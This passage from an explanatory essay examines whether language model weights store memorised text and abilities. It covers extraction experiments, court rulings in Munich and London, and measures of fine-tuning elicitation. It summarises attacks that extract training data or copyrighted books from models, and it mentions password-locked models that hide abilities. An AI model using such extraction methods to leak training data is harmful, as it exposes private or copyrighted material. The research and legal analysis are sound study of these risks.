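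In 11 of 16 runs, the published code reported a success, but the model then failed to produce the text under greedy decoding, so they had to change the criterion for success to an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. For Brunson's remark, this guarantees only about a 9 per cent chance of producing the whole sentence on each attempt (0.9²³), which is still far more than a model would normally give a sentence it had never seen.

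Brunson's prompt reused many of his own words. Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for such overlap, though they have not tested one. Even a prompt that shares no words with its target can carry it, because a token in a prompt can hold much more information than a token of ordinary prose. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen token can distinguish 32,000 possibilities, which is about 15 bits. Ordinary prose is far more constrained, and a good model might need only 3 bits per token to encode it. For a 20-token prompt and a 50-token text, this gives:

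prompt: 20 × 15 = 300 bits

text: 50 × 3 = 150 bits

The prompt is less than half as long as the text but can hold twice as much information. There are about 2³⁰⁰ such prompts and only about 2¹⁵⁰ comparable texts, so there are many prompts for every text. One of them may still not work, because the model's responses to meaningless strings would have to vary enough and the search would have to find the right string. Brunson's remark shows that both can happen. By the same estimate, its 23 tokens contain about 70 bits, and the prompt could hold 330.

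The same count suggests a better standard. Greedy decoding gives each prompt a single output, so the roughly 2⁷⁵ prompts of up to five tokens can elicit at most 2⁷⁵ different texts. If 2¹⁵⁰ texts of 50 tokens are equally plausible, at most one in 2⁷⁵ of them has a prompt that short. Finding such a prompt for a text chosen in advance would be excellent evidence that the model treats that text differently from others like it. Schwarzschild and the others illustrated their method with a four-token prompt for the 12 tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question." This example does not meet the standard, because the prompt takes 60 bits to specify and the text only about 36. The prompt also contained the quotation's opening words.

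The inventors ran controls, and their procedure never found a shorter prompt for random strings of tokens or for sentences from recent news articles. This result was almost certain for the random strings. Each of their tokens carries as much information as a token of the prompt, so by the same counting argument fewer than one in 10,000 can have a shorter prompt. The news sentences were a fairer test, but the inventors ran it on a different family of models from the models used for their main results.

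### Memorised text that nobody could extract

Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. They chose four books from Books3, a collection of pirated books in the model's training data, and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training data ends. For example, they paired Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with his *The Secret of Secrets*. At overlapping positions through both books, they gave the model 50 tokens and recorded the probability of the next 50. They removed borrowed passages, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, then used the highest remaining probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

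By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* came from the same collection, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold. A book's presence in the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether the weights contain its text.

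This method does not guarantee a false-positive rate, because overlapping passages from one book are not independent samples from a population. The threshold also depends on a single control book, and a more predictable book would have raised it. But even with thresholds 100,000 times as high, the model still counted as having memorised 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 per cent of the three books.

The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 for each of the 50 tokens. That is too high for ordinary prediction to explain, but far too low for anyone to obtain the passage by repeated sampling. For small p, the number of attempts n needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success is:

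n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a probability of 10⁻²¹, that means 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand per second, they would take about 95 billion years, nearly seven times the age of the universe.

A limit of 100,000 attempts is more realistic. To appear almost certainly within that limit, a passage needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or an average of 0.81 per token, and only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* reaches that level. The figure rises to 18.7 per cent if up to five tokens may differ from the original. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text extractable only if it passes the test for memorisation and appears almost certainly within a realistic number of attempts. Sampling every passage 100,000 times and looking for exact matches would miss about four fifths of the text that, by their measure, the weights store.

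Which text can be extracted also depends on how the software picks tokens. Beam search, which keeps a pool of promising continuations instead of drawing one at random, recovered 10.4 per cent of the book word for word, using roughly as much computation as 20 random attempts. This included 1.8 per cent of the book that random sampling would not have reached within 100,000 attempts.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar effect in models that do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them over a chosen number of steps. When it fills two blanks in the same step, neither choice can depend on the other. Suppose the correct first word has a probability of 0.5, and the correct second word has a probability of 0.3 without the first in place and 0.9 with it. The model then gets both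 words right 15 per cent of the time if it fills the blanks together, and 45 per cent of the time if it fills the first blank before the second. Luo and colleagues prove that splitting the steps into smaller ones, without changing the order, never lowers the chance of exact reproduction, provided that additional correct context never makes the remaining words less likely. In one of their examples, a model reproduced an email address from its training data with the maximum number of steps but not with a single step, although its weights were the same.

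Even comparisons between models can change with the number of queries. With fewer queries, Nasr and colleagues extracted more distinct training text from Pythia 1.4B than from the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but with many more queries the order reversed. When they tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) with their standard procedure, it seemed to have memorised almost nothing. They then spent about $200 on a different procedure and extracted more than ten thousand training examples, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of web text.

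In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and others measured how much of a book commercial models reproduce in long, nearly exact blocks. According to a summary by Luo and colleagues, Ahmed's team obtained substantial portions of books still in copyright.

### Short matches and detailed prompts

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models can reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, and tested them on 81 copyrighted books. GPT-4o summarised each excerpt of 300 to 500 words in about half the length, and the fine-tuned model wrote 100 versions from that summary. The researchers then measured the share of the book's words that fell within any run of five or more words matching one of these outputs, excluding five-word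 runs that also appeared in the summary.

The longest run of reproduced text in a single output exceeded 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by more than thirty other authors, which they cannot have learned from the fine-tuning examples.

Cooper criticises this study for counting five-word matches. He accepts the long runs as genuine extraction but rejects the percentages. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and a phrase such as "two cups on the table" that a model writes once is counted everywhere it occurs in the book. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent, although no output contained more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

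The summaries are also a problem because they can help a model produce matching text that it hasn't memorised. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam, the late hour and a walk down to the marsh. A model that has never seen the book could easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". Those eight words would count as memorised because the summary does not contain five of them in a row.

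Liu and colleagues could have tested both objections with a matched comparison, running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ends. Instead, they varied the fine-tuning data and found much less reproduction after fine-tuning on synthetic stories. But GPT-4o still scored 19.4 per cent on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* in that experiment, compared with 6.3 per cent before any fine-tuning, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. Cooper objects that a score of 19.4 per cent cannot be treated as almost no extraction in a control and as nearly a fifth of a book in the main results.

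A version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that differs from the one Cooper quotes breaks the matches down by length. In tests on other authors' books after fine-tuning on Murakami, 76.6 per cent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. Matches covered 48.5 per cent of a book on average, so the runs of 50 or more covered roughly 3 per cent. But with GPT-4o, these long runs covered 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 per cent of *The Hunger Games*, so the case for memorisation of these books holds without the short matches.

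The same version describes two controls for chance overlap. One compares the test books with unrelated books, and the other compares them with the outputs generated for those unrelated books. Liu and colleagues report that the overlap expected by chance is well below their main results. These controls account for common phrases but not for details leaked by the prompt, because a summary of an unrelated novel does not supply the test book's names and events.

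Liu and colleagues also checked whether summaries that resembled their excerpts more closely led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all within 0.09 of zero. This is good evidence that the summaries do not explain the longest matches, but weak evidence about the five-word runs that make up most of the coverage. A more persuasive finding is that 39.9 per cent of GPT-4o's matching runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book from the one the summary described. A summary may share names and phrases with another chapter, but it is unlikely to contain a long run of that chapter's wording.

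Their argument about where the models got the books again depends on what counts as a copy. They searched two collections of web text, totalling more than eight trillion tokens, for the longest passages they had extracted from each book. About 90 per cent of the passages over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13 per cent had no match when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. Since 80 of the 81 books appear in known pirate collections, the developers may well have trained on complete copies. But most of the long passages are also on the web in slightly altered form, so the models could have learned many of them from there.

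Cooper also objects that the procedure is expensive and of little use to a reader. He estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least $11,500. The procedure also requires the book, both to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order. These objections matter a great deal to whether the outputs could replace the book in the market, which is a question for the courts, but much less to whether the weights store the text. The test on *The Da Vinci Code* also required the book, since every prompt was 50 tokens copied from it.

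## How courts have moved from outputs to copies in the model

A chatbot's reply can infringe copyright whether its words came from the weights or from a web page, so a rights holder who only wants to stop the replies does not have to show what the weights contain. The contents of the weights matter when the rights holder claims that the model itself is an unlawful copy. This claim is a greater threat to developers, because a filter can block a reply but does not change the weights. OpenAI told the Munich court that an order against copies in its models would force it to stop operating in Germany.

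According to Lemley and Cooper, courts and litigants paid little attention to the legal status of the model itself until November 2025. That month, courts in London and Munich ruled on it a week apart.

### The argument in GEMA v OpenAI

LG München I moved from ChatGPT's replies to a copy in the model in roughly six steps:

1. OpenAI had trained its models on the nine lyrics, which it did not dispute.
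2. When GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions, ChatGPT returned recognisable versions without searching the web.
3. Neither the questions nor chance can explain those replies.
4. The model's parameters therefore contain the lyrics in reproducible form.
5. In law, any physical fixation of a work is a copy if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, even indirectly.
6. The models therefore embody copies of the lyrics.

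The first step matters because the judges relied on the undisputed fact that the lyrics were in the training data. Meese, by contrast, writes that the comparison between lyrics and replies convinced them even without knowledge of the training data. For cases where the training data is unknown, the judges pointed to another method, which measures how confident the model is in the words it produces.

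OpenAI mainly disputed the third step. It objected that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times and had set up custom versions of the chatbot as experts who knew all song lyrics. It also pointed out that nearly all the replies contained mistakes, and called them hallucinations, or inventions by the model. These objections don't explain the replies very well. An instruction to act as an expert on lyrics doesn't contain any lyrics, and a few extra attempts hardly raise the odds of producing a whole verse by accident. Mistakes in a reply also don't explain how the model got most of a verse right.

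A better objection is that the lyrics may have been predictable. The judges wrote that neither chance nor statistical regularities had produced the replies because the lyrics were long and complex, but that mainly counts against chance. Lyrics rhyme, repeat themselves and use stock phrases, so a model might guess some of them. GEMA could have tested this by asking the same questions about similar songs released after the training data ends. ChatGPT would presumably not have produced the right verses from those titles alone, so the missing control probably made no difference here, but it could matter for a short or conventional text. The judges considered it enough that a model trained on the lyrics can generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce them, and a model can meet that standard by guessing a line.

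The mistakes in the replies also limit what the court could infer. The judges defined memorisation as the complete adoption of training data in the parameters, and found that the models had taken over the lyrics completely. GEMA argued that the models store the lyrics unaltered and that random sampling introduces the errors. This was partly testable, because programmers can request token probabilities through OpenAI's interface. If the correct word was the most likely one wherever a reply went wrong, sampling probably caused the errors. If a wrong word was more likely, the model had probably not retained that line exactly. The judges instead compared the texts. The comparison is good evidence that the models contain the lyrics recognisably, but not that they contain them completely. This point would have helped OpenAI little, since the order covers the lyrics "in whole or in part".

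### Learned patterns and compressed files

OpenAI argued more broadly that its models do not store any specific training data. It said that their parameters reflect relationships between words learned from the entire training set, and that no identifiable part of them represents a particular lyric. It also said that the probability of a given sequence arises only when the model processes a prompt, and that researchers use "memorisation" to mean only that a model can generate text identical to its training text.

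The judges replied that the law can leave open how memorisation works. It did not matter to them whether this is called storing, copying or reflecting learned patterns, as long as the lyrics are reproducibly contained in the model. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards the parts of a recording that people cannot hear and still counts as a copy in EU case law. They also mentioned a type of JPEG file that scatters a picture's information across the file. GEMA therefore did not have to point to a distinct block of data. Some legal scholars had derived such a requirement from decisions of the EU Court of Justice, but the judges traced the passage they relied on to a dispute over a spreadable cheese, in which the EU court had refused to treat the cheese's taste as a protected work because taste is subjective and variable.

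The judges were right that a learned pattern can also be a stored text. Weights that make a particular verse very likely after its title contain information about that verse, even if it is spread across many of them. The model does need a prompt to produce the verse, as OpenAI said, but an MP3 file also needs software to decode it before it makes a sound. OpenAI also told the court that it could not rule out such replies because training cannot be reversed and no known method makes a model unlearn particular content. That explanation was hard to reconcile with its position, since a model whose weights retained nothing specific to a text would have nothing to unlearn.

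The MP3 comparison explains why an imperfect and scattered encoding can legally be a copy, but it doesn't show that a model contains one. Anyone with an MP3 file can play it and hear what it contains. A model's weights have no index, and the same question may bring out one song but not another, so evidence of such an encoding has to come from the model's replies.

### A music generator

In LG München I (2026), decided on 31 July, the court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates recordings. The case concerned six songs, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht", whose lyrics had also featured in the OpenAI case. The court forbade Suno to copy the songs in Germany by storing them as parameters or other data structures. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court again treated memorisation in the model as a reproduction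 and regarded the prompts as relatively simple.

The prompts supplied much more than the questions to ChatGPT did. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", so the words in the resulting recordings are no evidence that the model had stored anything. The evidence has to come from the music, because the prompts did not specify melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA argued that the lyrics hardly restricted which tune the model could produce, because they determine only which syllables are stressed.

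The number of attempts also matters. GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and four times for "Mambo No. 5", and Suno produces two recordings per prompt. By its own account, GEMA then chose the recording of each song that documented the infringement most strikingly. If one recording in a hundred resembled the original by accident, the chance of at least one such resemblance would be about 8 per cent among the eight recordings for "Mambo No. 5" and about 97 per cent among the 352 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht".

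The real rate of accidental resemblance is presumably much lower for a whole chorus, and GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing recordings. If most of the 352 recordings contained the tune, selection would not be a serious objection. But a match in the best of 352 recordings is weaker evidence than a match in a typical one, and a fair control would need the same number of attempts, with the best chosen in the same way.

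### What the High Court decided in Getty

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the time of trial that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It abandoned its claims about training and about the model's outputs. Its main remaining copyright claim was secondary infringement, which means importing or dealing in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy".

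Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy under section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 because Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made the model's weights in the United Kingdom. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) points out that Getty did not argue that the model was itself a copy of its photographs or that it stored any of them.

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, like software on a cloud server. But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy, because on the evidence they had never contained or stored one (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", as quoted in IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law.

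The court therefore ruled that a model which has never held a copy of a work is not an infringing copy, even if its developer copied works to train it. The judge did not have to decide whether a model's outputs can prove that it stores a work, because Getty did not claim that the model stored its works and no longer relied on outputs for its copyright case.

The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of Getty. The outcomes differ, but the factual findings are compatible, because OpenAI's models may well contain nine lyrics while Stable Diffusion contains none of Getty's photographs. They would conflict if the judge's remark about patterns applied to weights in general. That remark would then amount to OpenAI's defence and be mistaken for the same reason.

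### Appeals and the EU Court of Justice

Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody has made an actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing before the Court of Appeal in 2026. Even a win would not show that Stable Diffusion stores Getty's photographs, because the argument does not require it to.

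Neither Munich ruling was final when law firms reported on the Suno decision. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* described the OpenAI judgment as under appeal, and CMS noted that the Suno judgment was not yet final. The judges in the OpenAI case saw no need to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. They considered the law on reproduction clear enough and pointed to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, already pending there.

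Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court has since suggested Google could be liable for Gemini chatbot responses that infringe copyright. The opinion appears to concern the Hungarian case. Holding Google liable for a response would not show that the model's weights contain the article it reproduces, because the chatbot may have fetched the article from the web.

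### When extraction is straightforward

American courts have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. As of 2026, they had not yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a particular work (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, the judge considered memorisation only as a risk that the model would output the books and harm the market for them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

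Lemley and Cooper find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful. They predict that, under current law, American courts will most likely take a functional approach and find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented defendants in such cases, including Meta and Anthropic, but had no clients as of July 2026.

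This test differs from the scientific question of whether the weights encode a text, because how easily someone can extract the text also depends on their tools, budget and prior knowledge. For example, most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorised of *The Da Vinci Code* would not appear within a realistic number of attempts. If a court found no copy for that reason, it would have shown that the text is hard to extract, but the weights could still store most of the book.

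A court's finding on whether a model contains a copy could also change while the weights stay the same. ChatGPT seemed to have memorised almost nothing until Nasr and colleagues tried a different extraction procedure, so a court could reasonably have found no copy before their result and a copy afterwards. The court would also have to decide whether to test the weights alone or the product with its filters.

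LG München I held that a model can contain a copy of a work even if making the work perceptible is difficult and takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. The court acknowledged that legal scholars disagree on this. A text that only an expert with the weights could extract might therefore be a copy in Munich but not in the United States.

Even the Munich approach may not cover everything that a model has memorised. Researchers could detect some passages of *The Da Vinci Code* only by using the original text. These passages are stored in the weights, but nobody without the book could read them from the model. It is unclear whether they meet the requirement that a copy can make the work perceptible. The Munich judges did not have to decide this, because ChatGPT had returned the lyrics when asked.

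## Fine-tuning: bringing out an ability or teaching it

Researchers who suspect that a model has a hidden ability often fine-tune it on examples of the task, because an ability such as translating, unlike a lyric, has no original text to check an output against. Suppose a model correctly translates 5 per cent of sentences from a rare language before fine-tuning and 80 per cent afterwards. The same scores could result whether the examples taught the model the language or it already knew the language and learned only to translate each sentence instead of commenting on it.

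Donoway and colleagues call fine-tuning elicitation when it brings out an ability the model already had, and teaching when the training data supplies the ability. Only elicitation allows us to infer from the fine-tuned model's success that the original weights stored the ability. The distinction also matters for safety, because people with little data or computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous ability that they could not teach.

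### Counting what the examples supplied

A model that already has an ability should need only enough information from fine-tuning to recognise the task. In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much information a model takes from its training examples. Like the compression definition of memorisation, it counts the −log₂ p bits needed to encode an answer to which the model gives probability p. On a yes-or-no question, encoding the correct answer takes 1 bit if the model is guessing and about 0.1 bits if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.93.

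The measurement follows the model through its first pass over n training examples. The model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to the first question, the researcher notes how many bits the correct answer takes, and the training procedure updates the weights on that example. The updated model then does the same with the second question, and so on. The total is called MDL, for minimum description length:

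MDL = −log₂ p₀(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ | xₙ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th question and its answer, and pᵢ is the model after i examples. Training may continue for more passes. At the end, the researcher measures the test loss, the average number of bits that the finished model needs for the answer to a new question of the same kind. The excess description length, or EDL, is:

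EDL = MDL − n × test loss

Donoway and colleagues explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model and an agreed training procedure. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She could send Bob the trained weights, but that might take billions of bits. Instead, she sends the answers one at a time, encoded with the current model's probabilities, and both make the same update after each answer. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice, and her messages total MDL bits. If they went on to n new questions, sending the answers would still take n × test loss bits. EDL is the difference between these two totals, the bits Alice would no longer need to send because the model has absorbed that information.

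Suppose Alice's answers are the results of 1,000 coin flips. Each takes about 1 bit to encode, so MDL is about 1,000 bits. New flips also take 1 bit each, however long the model trains, so EDL is close to zero. With enough passes, the model could memorise all 1,000 results, and its weights would then store about 1,000 bits. EDL excludes these bits because it counts only information that helps with new questions. It can be negative if memorising the old flips makes the model overconfident about new ones.

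### A sudden drop and a slow decline

Two hypothetical models, A and B, train on the same 1,000 yes-or-no examples. Both start at 1 bit per answer and end at 0.1. Model A stays at 1 bit for five examples and then drops straight to 0.1. Model B improves evenly over the first 500 examples, averaging 0.55 bits per answer. Encoding the answers to 1,000 new questions would take 100 bits with either finished model.

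A: (5 × 1 + 995 × 0.1) − 100 = 4.5 bits

B: (500 × 0.55 + 500 × 0.1) − 100 = 225 bits

The finished models perform equally well, but B has absorbed fifty times as much information from its examples. A's 4.5 bits are enough to pick out one of about 23 equally likely tasks, which suggests that A could already do the task and the examples showed which one the trainer wanted. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A single example may show which kind of response the trainer wants. B's 225 bits suggest that it learned something new from its examples.

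The two patterns also differ in how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. The following figures assume that training stops after the given number of examples and that the test loss equals the loss at that point.

| Training examples | A: EDL per example | B: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 bits | 0.0045 bits |
| 100 | 0.045 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 500 | 0.009 bits | 0.45 bits |
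| 1,000 | 0.0045 bits | 0.225 bits |

For A, the value falls from the fifth example on because later examples add nothing, while for B it rises until the model has learned the task. Donoway and colleagues expect this rise when a task has many parts and the model needs examples of all of them. With 20 equally common parts, it takes about 72 random examples on average to cover them all.

Neither pattern is proof. A model might learn a trivial new rule, such as answering yes whenever a sentence contains a number, from five examples, and 4.5 bits could be all there was to teach. Conversely, a model that already has an ability may need 500 examples to show it if the trainer chooses a very low learning rate. Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL depends on the training method, and they recommend counting only the bits of the answer itself, since a model may also have to learn an unfamiliar format.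 EDL is also an average over the test questions, so learning something large that applies to only 1 per cent of them will barely affect it.

EDL also does not count the questions Bob receives as information that the trainer supplied, even though the model may learn from any explanations or worked solutions they contain.

### The companion experiments

Donoway and colleagues also preview a companion study, apparently *Bits That Count*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. The preview covers arithmetic and reasoning tasks and models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families with 1 to 14 billion weights. As the training set grew, EDL per answer token fell steadily on tasks the researchers classed as elicitation but first rose on tasks they classed as teaching. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single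 example can often elicit much of a model's maximum performance.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with operator signs, so they knew the models had it. They then measured a related task. The earlier teaching changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

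Adapters are small sets of new weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. They fell clearly behind ordinary fine-tuning once EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight in elicitation, but only above 1 bit per trainable weight in teaching.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random strings and found that they stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight on a small model. The threshold for teaching may therefore reflect an adapter's limited capacity. The threshold for elicitation is far too low to be explained this way, and Donoway and colleagues leave its theoretical basis open.

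### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

EDL currently applies to supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer supplies the answers. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a maths or programming problem, an automatic checker scores each as right or wrong, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The trainer never shows the model a solution, so it may seem that the model either discovered any skill that appears during training or already had it.

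In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

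Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of attempts, and training raises the first to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But within 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only one. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, success on the training problems in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while success within 256 attempts fell.

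They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models and that training made it more reliable. In support, they report that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though they tested only two problems with 16 solutions each. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise success at every number of attempts, as one would expect when the training data brings in outside knowledge.

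A correct answer among many attempts may also be a guess. Yue and colleagues used problems from AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. They therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly. On AIME, the figure was five out of six, with one unclear case set aside. The results for programming were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

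The same problem arises when we infer that a base model stores something because it sometimes produces it. Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes for fictitious users in a model's training questions. Before training, the model's loss on a code averaged 9.1 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 550. A model with that probability would produce the code at least once in 256 attempts about 37 per cent of the time, even though it could not know a number the researchers had just made up. If training with rewards then made the model produce the code reliably, the training would have taught it the code. Success over many attempts is therefore good evidence of storage only if a model without the relevant knowledge would rarely succeed in as many attempts.

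### Longer training and accessible support

Yue and colleagues leave open whether more reinforcement learning could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. When they raised the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, results improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

Longer training could go further, because the model makes each round of attempts with its updated weights. Suppose a hard problem requires two unusual steps, each of which the base model takes once in 1,000 attempts. The base model can take either step, but it will take both only about once in a million attempts. If easier problems reward each step separately, training can make both common, and the model may then solve the hard problem regularly.

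*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised success both at the first attempt and within 256 attempts, for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The researchers first found problems at or beyond the limit of what a model could solve, then gave it guidance from a teacher on them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not that rewards alone can do so, since the teacher may have supplied the missing reasoning.

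Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. In May 2026, Li and Liu, in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, defined a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget. They say training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to the set. The type of training does not determine which of these happens. Supervised examples may add solutions that the model would never have found, and rewards may only strengthen what it already does.

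Li and Liu explain how elicitation can still produce a large improvement. Many forms of reinforcement learning penalise a model for moving away from its base. The ideal result of such training gives an answer y the probability

q(y) = p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀ is the base model's probability, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 96 per cent, but a probability of 1 in a billion rises only to about 1 in 45,000.

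The penalty often ties a model to its base less closely than the formula suggests, because researchers often use a much weaker penalty or none. At a β of 0.001, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make almost any rewarded answer dominant. The practical limit is usually that the model must produce a correct answer before training can reward it. With eight attempts per problem, an answer with a probability of 1 in a billion will almost never appear.

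Accessible support also depends on the budget, as Li and Liu acknowledge. If a base model finds an answer once in 10,000 attempts, someone who makes 256 attempts will probably miss it, and someone who makes 100,000 will almost certainly find it. The same training could count as creation for the first person and elicitation for the second. Accessible support, like usable information, therefore describes what people can get out of a model better than it describes what the weights store. For example, the models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* store certain abilities but show them only when the prompt contains a password.

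### Training thirteen numbers

Another approach is to limit in advance how much the trainer can add. LoRA, a popular type of adapter, adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each large matrix of weights. Even at its smallest setting, this means training about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, devised a version called TinyLoRA that can go down to a single number. It changes a weight matrix W to:

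W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix, and the matrices P are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91 per cent on GSM8K when reinforcement learning adjusted 13 such numbers. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper's text puts the untrained model at 76 per cent, while its results table gives 88.2 per cent for this model and 76 per cent for a smaller one. The average score across six sets of maths problems is more informative. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 trained numbers, and to 55.2 per cent when all 7.6 billion weights were trainable, so the 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the full improvement.

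Each of the update's 13 numbers takes 16 bits, so the whole update can carry at most 208 bits of information about the training data. That is less than 0.03 bits for each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. The update is too small to contain the solutions or the mathematics needed to find them, so nearly everything the trained model uses to solve the problems must come from its original weights.

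This argument works only if the researchers choose the rest of the method without using the training data. In the random image-recognition networks, for example, the choice of which weights to keep contained all the learning. In TinyLoRA, such choices can carry much less information from the data. The matrices P are random, and picking the best of seven learning rates, as Morris and colleagues did, adds less than 3 bits.

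*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for weights chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. Training more weights weakens the bound on how much information they can carry. At 32 bits each, 100 weights can carry at most 3,200 bits, but 10,000 can carry 320,000, enough for a novel by the estimate used earlier.

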